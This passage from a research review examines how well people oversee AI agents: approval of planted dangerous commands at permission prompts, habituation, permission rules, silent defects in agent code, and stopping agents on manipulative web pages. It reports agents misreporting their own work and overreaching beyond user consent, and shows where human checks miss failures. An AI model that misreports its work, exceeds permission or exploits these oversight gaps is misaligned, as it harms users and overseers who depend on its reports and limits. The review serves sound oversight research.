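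These supervisors were AI models, but the same scoring would work for people. It requires an environment that software can restore and a definite test of success. It also measures the decision to step in together with the replacement action, whereas a person who only presses stop leaves the task unfinished. Canale and Soulis discarded 40 of 143 candidate runs because their outcomes were not nearly the same on every replay. Human overseers would probably disagree most about these runs, since they could have gone either way.

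### Stops that depend on the user

A test of success also assumes that everyone wants the same result. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 400 recorded sessions in which 20 people used a web agent that they could pause or take over from. Participants stepped in to correct errors, to handle pages that the agent couldn't operate, and because the agent was going against their preferences. Some, for instance, had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised that they cared about the brand only when they saw what the agent was doing. Stopping the agent at that point is necessary for a shopper who wants one particular brand, but it is a false stop for a shopper who would take any.

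From this dataset, called CowCorpus, Guo and colleagues describe four styles of intervention:

- Hands-off users rarely intervene.
- Hands-on users intervene often and trade control back and forth with the agent.
- Collaborative users step in selectively, earlier in the task, and hand control back.
- Takeover users step in seldom and late, then tend to finish the task themselves.

The researchers set their clustering method to produce four groups, so the number four is not a finding. All 20 people did the same ten standard tasks, among others, so differences in the tasks can't fully explain the styles. But the styles don't show that every user was right by their own standards. A hands-off user may have been easy to please or may have missed failures, and nobody independently marked which interventions were necessary.

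### Which failures have an answer key

Answer keys are most reliable when they cover actions that break an explicit instruction or that hardly anyone would allow, such as an unrequested command to wipe a disk. Examples include the forbidden requests in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues and the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. In these cases, missed failures and false stops can be counted as errors by the overseer.

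A test of the finished work can show whether a run failed, but not when the overseer should have stepped in. Replaying the run, if the environment allows it, can show whether a particular intervention helped. Otherwise, it is more defensible to judge the overseer's timing against a range of acceptable steps or a limit on the damage than against a single correct step.

When it is unclear whether an agent had permission to act, as when it moves a meeting after being asked to look for conflicts, only some cases have an agreed right answer. Experimenters can score overseers only on cases where annotators are unanimous, but that removes the hardest decisions and probably makes overseers look better than they are. Comparing overseers' decisions with the spread of annotators' votes keeps those cases in.

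There is no usable general answer key for when to interrupt an agent that is struggling but may recover, or one whose task depends on preferences the user has never stated. Only the user can decide what they prefer, and the toothpaste shoppers could not have decided in advance. In such cases, a catch rate measures how closely an overseer agrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

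## Dangerous actions approved at permission prompts

A permission prompt gives an overseer the best chance to stop a dangerous action, but in experiments people approve many of the actions they should refuse.

### One planted command

In the largest of these experiments, which Anthropic announced in August 2026, a vendor replaced one prompt in each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it (13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way). Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check let through.

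Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The announcement doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, part of the drop may come from differences in who reaches a fiftieth prompt. For example, someone who approves quickly will get through more prompts than someone who reads them.

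Declining attention during the session explains only about three percentage points of the misses, because most testers approved the command even when they saw it early. Overall, 86% approved it, and about 83% would have approved it if all the testers had done as well as those who saw it early.

The testers may have had little reason to care whether a command was harmful. The code wasn't theirs, and approving was the quickest way to get on with the task. Someone who loses nothing by missing a failure, but is delayed by stopping a safe action, does best to approve everything. People guarding their own work would presumably refuse more often, though this experiment doesn't measure how much more.

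The testers' job may also have been easier than real oversight because they knew someone was evaluating them and the planted command was plainly dangerous. Real mistakes can look more reasonable. Anthropic's earlier post on the automated check describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a software project. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. People who approve a plainly dangerous command are unlikely to catch a mistake like that.

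The announcement also gives no false-stop rate for the testers, so their sensitivity is unknown. If they also refused 13.6% of the harmless prompts, they couldn't tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of the harmless prompts, their pooled d′ would be about 0.8, and if they refused one in 1,000, it would be about 2. Then they would have been better at recognising danger than the volunteers who saw plain prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study, who had a d′ of 1.26 and caught 45% of unsafe requests. The testers would have caught fewer only because they required much more evidence before refusing.

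The comparison with the automated check is also incomplete without the rate at which the testers blocked acceptable actions. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions, Anthropic found that the check blocked 0.4% of the acceptable ones, and the testers' rate might have been lower or higher.

The check's own catch rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the check stopped actions that crossed the limits of what the user had already approved, such as deleting a folder in a different project. When the researchers replayed 50 real work sessions, it stopped only 6 of 291 such actions. They were promoting their own permission system, and they acknowledge that Anthropic's check was not built to enforce these limits. But their result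 shows that the 89% applies to plainly dangerous commands, which the check is meant to block.

Anthropic has a stake in the result, so an independent replication would be valuable. The 75-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but it compares the check with testers clicking through prompts in someone else's project. In the earlier post, Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

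### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, while its earlier post put the figure at 93%. The company interprets the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the figure doesn't measure what share of dangerous actions users approve, because most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands.

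Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of prompts, which is more than real users do. An overseer who approved everything would have a rate only 0.1 percentage points higher, so the approval rate can't distinguish an overseer who catches every dangerous command from one who catches none. Users who refuse 3% of prompts would refuse 30 in every 1,000, and at most one of those refusals would stop something dangerous. The rest would be false stops or attempts to steer the agent towards a different method.

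By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This is good evidence that people don't just agree to whatever appears on the screen, and it suggests that they read the plans. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and it arrives before the agent has done the work, when changes are easier to make. A user might reject a safe plan because they prefer a different database, so the rejection rate doesn't show how often users would notice a dangerous plan.

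Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. By these grades, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval involved serious harm from an action the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

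These data are observational, and people who turned on the automated check, which was still optional at the time, may have had different tasks or more experience than those who didn't. Even if harm was equally common in both modes, the percentages would differ if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one. The 6.3% also doesn't measure how often people approved something harmful. Users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, so in some of those sessions the overseer may never have seen the harmful action.

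### Habituation to warnings

Habituation, the decline in people's response to a prompt they've seen many times, is an old problem in computer security. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), a brain-imaging study, found a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings less and less. The decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance.

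If people stop looking that quickly, many of Anthropic's testers may have been habituated before even the early dangerous commands appeared. Some may also have had the habit before the session, since Anthropic describes the testers as developers in a chart caption. Either would help explain a catch rate of only 17% early in the session. But a weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean that a person will miss a danger, and Anthropic's experiment didn't record whether testers read the prompts.

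Some warnings work despite repetition. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded over 25 million browser warnings as people used the web. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. One likely reason people heed browser warnings more than agents' prompts is that a browser warns about malware only when it has found something suspicious. A coding agent may ask before every command, so its user learns that the commands are nearly always harmless.

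The longest record of people approving agents' work comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that agents had proposed to open-source software. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

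Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents for good reason would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because people write them mainly when they object to something. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which is some evidence against a general improvement in the agents. The data are consistent with habituation but don't establish that reviewers missed more faults.

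### Why people approve

The number of prompts is the reason practitioners give most readily. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2026 said it was impossible to go through all the requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a tool meant to save time. Of the 107 people who answered their survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Of the 16 users in the study by Li and colleagues, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they click "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

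Many developers who carefully review agents' code still approve some types of action without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including deleting data, reading passwords and connecting to the internet. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

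Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also face more prompts, though the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for most types of action.

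Even people who read a prompt may not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, including accidents, demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. Problems with the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Some reports fell into both groups.

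In one example from that study, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the result. It also included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. The routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains, which the prompt doesn't show. These reports show that some prompts leave out what an attentive overseer would need to know, but they can't show how often people approve harmful commands, since hardly anyone posts about a prompt that worked.

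Pressure to finish makes people less willing to review what an agent is doing. One person told Salerno and colleagues that they often approved requests with little thought when hurrying to finish work. Another said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they decided not to read anything and just to test the result and ship it. Testing afterwards can reveal a broken feature but can't undo an action such as deleting a database.

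In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. If Anthropic's testers were like these practitioners, we would expect them to have checked the planted command more carefully too. But people can give a dangerous command extra attention only after they have read enough of it to see that it is dangerous, and someone clicking through a series of similar prompts may not read that far.

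The best way to improve prompts depends on whether people fail to read them or fail to understand them. If people who read the planted command refused it 80% of the time, a catch rate of 13.6% means only about one tester in six read it. Making the command easier to understand wouldn't help the other five unless it also got their attention. An overseer who reads everything but can't tell what a script will do needs a clearer description. The organised display that Hossain and colleagues tested helped volunteers who were already paying attention to each request, but it might do less for someone on their fiftieth prompt of the day.

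### Rules instead of prompts

Many users avoid these prompts by telling the agent not to ask. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some rules allow any command, and many more allow anything that runs through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

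Catch rates at the prompt overstate these users' protection, because they can't refuse a command that never produces a prompt. If a quarter of dangerous commands arose in sessions without prompts, for example, a 13.6% catch rate at the prompt would be only about 10% overall. Permanently approving a whole tool is just as permissive. In the sessions that Li and colleagues replayed, it would have let through all 291 actions that exceeded the user's earlier consent.

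More careful rules might protect people better, since users could decide what to forbid before they are busy or tired. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel arrangements. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for what the user had asked.

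The other seven actions went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach. The assistant tried to phone the airport, buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions and private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

Participants used one of three permission designs:

- With case-by-case approval, they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
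- With model review, a language model allowed eight necessary actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaches, to the participant.
- With standing rules, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

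| | Case-by-case approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaches blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaches that reached a prompt | All | All | 199 of 245 |
| Share of those that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Standing rules blocked fewer overreaches than either alternative, although the difference from model review was not statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the first round, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the results were similar among the first 94 participants.

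The rules did little because participants rarely used them to decide in advance whether an action could run. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt. Participants then approved 133 of the 199 overreaches they saw, and another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. About nine in ten of the 148 overreaches that went ahead were therefore ones a participant had approved at a prompt.

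Choosing "ask" was reasonable for someone who didn't know what the assistant would try. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreaches, but also 11 actions that the user's request required. A ban on reading private information would have blocked two overreaches and no useful actions, but participants couldn't know that in advance, and only 10 of the 35 chose it.

People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreaches they saw, while people deciding case by case approved 40%. This difference is harder to explain. The two groups didn't see quite the same prompts, because "never" rules blocked some actions that cautious participants would probably have refused anyway. But even if every blocked action is counted as a refusal, 60% of overreaches still went ahead. Seeing fewer prompts can't fully explain the difference either, since people with model review saw about as many as people with standing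 rules and approved 46%. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already done their checking. The study wasn't designed to test this, and participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

People deciding case by case did far better than Anthropic's testers. They caught 59.6% of overreaches and refused only 5.9% of the necessary actions, for a pooled d′ of about 1.8. But they had the advantage of reading plain descriptions, such as a proposal to buy a $25 lounge pass, rather than shell commands. They also made only 18 decisions in a session of about 11 minutes, and seven of those called for a refusal, so they had little chance to get used to harmless prompts. Nothing real was at stake for them either, so low stakes alone probably don't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly.

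Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. An action can go beyond a request and still be welcome, and 88% of the people deciding case by case let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, their catch rate would have been 68%. Other approvals are harder to excuse, because participants had answered questions about the same kinds of action before the day began. In the standing-rules group, participants were prompted about 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but these approvals were missed failures by the standard they had set a few minutes earlier.

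## Failures missed in work that looks finished

An agent usually presents its finished work as complete, and it may be wrong. Reviewing that work should still be easier than answering permission prompts, since the reviewer has more time and can test the result. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or complained. In 22.6% of the 16,118 episodes it found, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as such episodes became rarer overall.

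Logs like these contain only the failures that developers noticed. Developers probably miss many others, since 51% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they find it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Only 38% said they rely on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In another two, it made an error that caused the supplied tests to fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, its code passed the tests but contained a silent defect, which is an error that no failed test or warning reveals.

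Participants' work had to pass the supplied tests before they could hand it in, but they were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants repaired the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome (39%). This rate depends heavily on the defects chosen. Nine of 12 participants caught an error in a billing program, but only one of 12 caught that a program for merging overlapping class times also wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The paper doesn't report how often participants tried to repair code that was already correct, so their ability to distinguish defective code from correct code is unknown.

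### Where the checks went wrong

The billing program was supposed to calculate each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds. For a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund, it gave a total of $50 instead of zero.

A participant could find this error by reading the code closely. Otherwise, they had to go beyond the supplied tests, try an example with a refund, realise that the total was wrong, and correct the code. The researchers traced all 71 tasks through these stages. The table shows where each attempt ended and uses the billing program as an example.

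| Outcome | What this could mean for the billing program | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No check beyond the supplied tests | Handing in the code as soon as it passes | 6 |
| Only a generic check | Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| A check for a different problem | Trying a cancelled charge | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, misread | Trying a refund and accepting the $50 total | 5 |
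| Defect recognised but not repaired | Seeing that refunds are ignored but failing to fix the code | 4 |
| Defect repaired | Subtracting refunds from the total | 28 |

Participants missed defects most often because their extra checks didn't target a specific risk, and rarely because they made no extra check. When they did test a risk specific to the task, they usually succeeded at each later stage. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 of 40 such tasks, recognised it in 30 of those 35, and repaired it in 26 of those 30. They repaired two other defects without a targeted test.

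Whether a participant repaired the defect is a matter of fact, but the counts for the earlier stages are approximate because they depend partly on how the researchers classified participants' messages and tests. A second researcher who independently classified a sample agreed with 75% of the labels.

An agent's own checks are a weak test of its code. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined how ten agents checked their solutions to command-line tasks. The agents almost always ran a check, but they detected only 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired about half of those. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

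That last figure is low partly because the agents' first solutions were often wrong. If nine in ten had been right, a clean check would be correct about 95% of the time at the same error rates, but the agents would still miss nearly four in ten of their wrong solutions.

An agent can also write new tests, but then someone has to judge whether they are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied how well 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated condition. The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones, which gives a pooled d′ of only about 0.6.

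In the hardest example, a function was meant to return the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. The wrong assertion didn't remove duplicates from its own comparison, so it could raise an error when the function was working properly. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the mistake. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. Newer models presumably write fewer wrong ones, but that wouldn't make the remaining mistakes easier to see.

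Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a counterexample. But most looked for one only after something had made them suspicious.

In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers planted errors in a paper that an AI agent had written about its own research, and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers who had the paper and the code reported 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. Some of the other 20 may have been real faults. Another four reviewers, who could also question an AI auditor with access to the research records, reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched planted errors. With four people in each group, these results are only a rough guide.

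People notice larger errors more often. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of the largest errors, which were four points off. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments, for a pooled d′ of about 1.1.

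### Confidence, time and skill

Participants in the silent-defect experiment rarely suspected that they had missed something. They failed to repair the defect in 43 tasks, and after 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had repaired the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Kaufman and colleagues also found that average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong. An overseer's confidence is therefore almost no evidence that the work is correct.

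Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These averaged 4.14 out of 5 on tasks where participants caught the defect and 3.49 where they missed it. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness nearly a point higher on the task where they caught it. However, finding a defect may have made them feel they had been thorough. The ratings were also useful only when compared with the same person's usual ratings, because people who generally claimed to be thorough didn't necessarily check more than others.

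The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably predicted who would catch a defect. Typing was a better indicator, as participants spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they repaired the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't. They may have used those pauses to read and think, so a monitoring system that treats an idle keyboard as inattention could flag careful reviewers.

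Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that difference is the time spent making the repair. But the programmers who judged assertions had nothing to repair, and they also took longer when they recognised a wrong assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted one (97 seconds). This suggests that catching an error itself takes extra time.

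Spending more time on a review doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find a defect. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times program, where only one person caught the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing program, where nine did. A rule that makes reviewers wait before approving would do little to help someone who doesn't know what to test.

More skilled programmers repaired more of the silent defects. The six beginners repaired 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1%, and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. Participants rated their own skill, and the top and bottom groups are small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at catching the agent's mistakes.

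Kaufman and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence that programming experience or knowledge of Python improved people's judgements. This may be because their participants only had to judge someone else's check. In the silent-defect experiment, people had to think of a check themselves, run it and correct the code, so skill could have helped at more steps. But neither study was designed to test this explanation.

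### After feedback or a visible failure

The silent-defect experiment had two rounds of three tasks, and participants saw their first-round results before starting the second. They repaired 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second.

The clearest change in the second round was that they recognised defects more often when their checks had produced evidence of them, in 19 of 20 tasks compared with 11 of 15 in the first round. Their checks also seemed better targeted, but that difference could be due to chance. They didn't check more often, since they had gone beyond the supplied tests in more than 90% of tasks from the start.

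Everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice. Feedback may also have made people unusually suspicious. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, concluded that the questions might contain traps and checked more thoroughly. Users in ordinary work seldom get such feedback, and they may go a long time without finding a fault. Even with feedback, average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

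People respond much better to a fault once a failed test has revealed it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) inserted small, realistic bugs into AI-written code and gave it to programming students, who could see which test failed. The students often edited the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than when the failure came from a problem with their own prompt. Like silent defects, the inserted bugs were small and plausible, but the students didn't have to discover that something was wrong.

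A visible failure might also make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. In the silent-defect experiment, participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they repaired only one of 11 (9.1%).

This could mean that a single success is enough to restore people's trust, but the evidence is weak. The 11 tasks came from just six people. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how hard each defect was, but only two of the six defects appeared in both groups. Overall, participants caught about two in five silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in a round. If alertness does fade this quickly, people reviewing an agent that rarely fails will seldom be alert, even without the effects of a long watch.

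### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

A web agent's overseer may face dark patterns, which are page designs meant to mislead, such as pre-ticked consent boxes and false claims that an offer is about to end. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks alone and supervise OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. The supervisors watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal.

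Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The paper reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its results show that the rate when supervising was higher in ten, tied at 100% in four, and lower in two. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person can account for a difference of ten percentage points.

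The comparison is also with people working alone, not with Operator working alone. When the researchers earlier tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and paused at the other five to ask for confirmation. If the recordings followed the same pattern, the supervisors' judgement mattered most in those five tasks.

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
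|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors avoided these five manipulations 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. This still means that supervisors approved nearly half of the cases in which the agent had stopped to ask.

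Supervising doesn't seem to have made people better at recognising manipulation. They reported noticing no dark pattern 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. They avoided more manipulations when supervising because they often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower criterion for stopping than a higher sensitivity to manipulation. Every website contained manipulation, so the experiment can't show how many false stops the same caution would cause on ordinary pages.

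Supervisors also saw less of each page because they concentrated on what the agent was doing. Four said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, and missed manipulative claims about the others. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the page and realised they might be too small.

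The display may have made this worse. It showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed something. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out what the agent was doing left them less attention for the page.

A supervisor adds little protection if people and agents fall for the same tricks. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted dark patterns into 55 real websites and tested 29 people and five agents separately. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided guilt-inducing messages and fake signs of popularity more than 85% of the time. People are therefore least likely to catch some of the manipulations that agents most need help with.

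### When a stop button helps

Overseers can miss a failure because they never look for it, because they look in a way that can't reveal it, or because they misread the evidence. Radiologists' errors divide in a similar way. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early work by Kundel and Nodine, who tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest x-rays for nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, they looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, and in the remaining 45% they looked at it for longer but still got it wrong. These shares vary between studies, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that researchers have traditionally thought the three kinds of error were about equally common.

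The silent defects followed a different pattern. Of the 43 misses, the participant made no extra check in six (14%), used a check that couldn't reveal the defect in 28 (65%), misread the evidence in five (12%), and recognised the defect but didn't repair it in four (9%). One likely reason for the difference is that a nodule is already visible on the x-ray, whereas the evidence of a coding error often doesn't exist until somebody runs the right test.

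A stop button would clearly have helped only in those last four tasks. Someone who can't repair a billing program can still refuse to release it. If refusing had been enough, participants would have caught 32 of the 71 defects (45%) instead of 28. They would still have missed the rest, mostly because they were confident that the code was right and had no reason to press the button.

Reducing the other misses requires helping overseers before they decide whether to stop the agent. For the largest group, a list of untested requirements might have led someone to try a refund. People who misread the evidence might have noticed their mistake if the display had shown the expected total of $0 next to the program's $50. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests this kind of support but doesn't test it.

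Overseers can sometimes prevent harm by stopping an agent even when they haven't identified the problem. The web supervisors did this because something about the agent's behaviour looked odd. It works only if the failure produces an unexpected step and the overseer sees it in time. If a faulty billing program runs normally and passes its tests, even a very cautious overseer has nothing odd to react to.

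## Stopping an agent that was doing well

An overseer who stops an agent whenever something looks odd will sometimes halt work that was going well. People seldom notice this mistake. For example, if a wholesaler stops an agent that is sending out a price list correctly, the list goes out late and nobody finds out that the agent would have succeeded.

### What counts as a false stop

An interruption is a false stop if the agent had not broken any instructions and would have finished acceptably without help. A clumsy step that the agent would have repaired by itself doesn't make the stop correct. At a permission prompt, a denial is a false stop whenever the requested action was acceptable.

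A precautionary check can look like a false stop. Suppose the wholesaler pauses the run, opens the recipient list, sees 200 names and lets the agent continue. The pause takes a minute, but the wholesaler doesn't reject any of the agent's work. It becomes a false stop only if the wholesaler then cancels or redirects a run that was going well.

Users also stop agents because they have changed their minds. If the wholesaler decides halfway through the task that prices should rise by 4% instead of 3%, stopping the agent is right even though it did nothing wrong. Judging that stop by the old instructions would wrongly count it as the overseer's error. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) inserts a new message from the user partway through a task to test how web agents handle such changes.

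Stops based on preference are harder to classify because the same stop can be right for one user and wrong for another, as with the toothpaste shoppers. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people review agents' work and found a similar case, where an agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. Yan distinguishes between what a task requires and what a user wants. Someone may refuse a taxi booking that the task requires because they don't want software spending their money.

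The definition is most awkward when a stop was reasonable but unnecessary. Suppose the wholesaler sees the address search return 4,000 names and stops the agent, which was about to filter the list down to the 200 current customers. Stopping was sensible given what the wholesaler knew, but it was still a false stop because the mailing would have gone to the right people.

The false-stop rate should include reasonable stops, because the wholesaler loses the same work whether or not the stop was reasonable. Including them also helps researchers find bad displays. If the trace doesn't mention the upcoming filter, many careful people will stop the run, and researchers who excused all those stops would miss the problem with the trace. Any judgement about blame should still depend on what the overseer could see.

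### The few measured rates

In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 8.3% to 14.2% of acceptable requests. In Yan's permission study, participants deciding case by case refused 5.9% of necessary actions. When a model reviewed the actions first, they refused only 3.1%, but the model had already allowed eight of the 11 necessary actions. Participants refused the remaining three about 11% of the time.

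These false-stop rates may be higher than in everyday use because so many of the requests in both studies deserved refusal. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts. If nearly all of those prompts are harmless, the users' false-stop rate can't be much above 3%.

Many studies, including Anthropic's experiment with planted commands and the silent-defect experiment, don't report this error. Experimenters who want to know whether people notice danger naturally concentrate on the dangerous cases.

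### Interruptions in everyday use

Usage data show how often people interrupt agents, but not how often they are right to do so. In Claude Code data that Anthropic published in February 2026, the share of turns that users interrupt rises with experience from about 5% to 9%, even though more experienced users also use automatic approval more often.

The two trends are consistent if people are changing how they supervise. Suppose a new user denies a request at a permission prompt in four of every 100 turns and interrupts the agent in another five. After turning the prompts off, the same user can object only by interrupting, so they interrupt in nine of every 100 turns. The interruption rate has nearly doubled, but the user is objecting to the same work and is as accurate as before.

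Even if experienced users object more often, that wouldn't show that they judge better. If six turns in 100 go wrong, a user who interrupts nine times could catch all six and stop the agent needlessly three times, or catch only one and stop it needlessly eight times.

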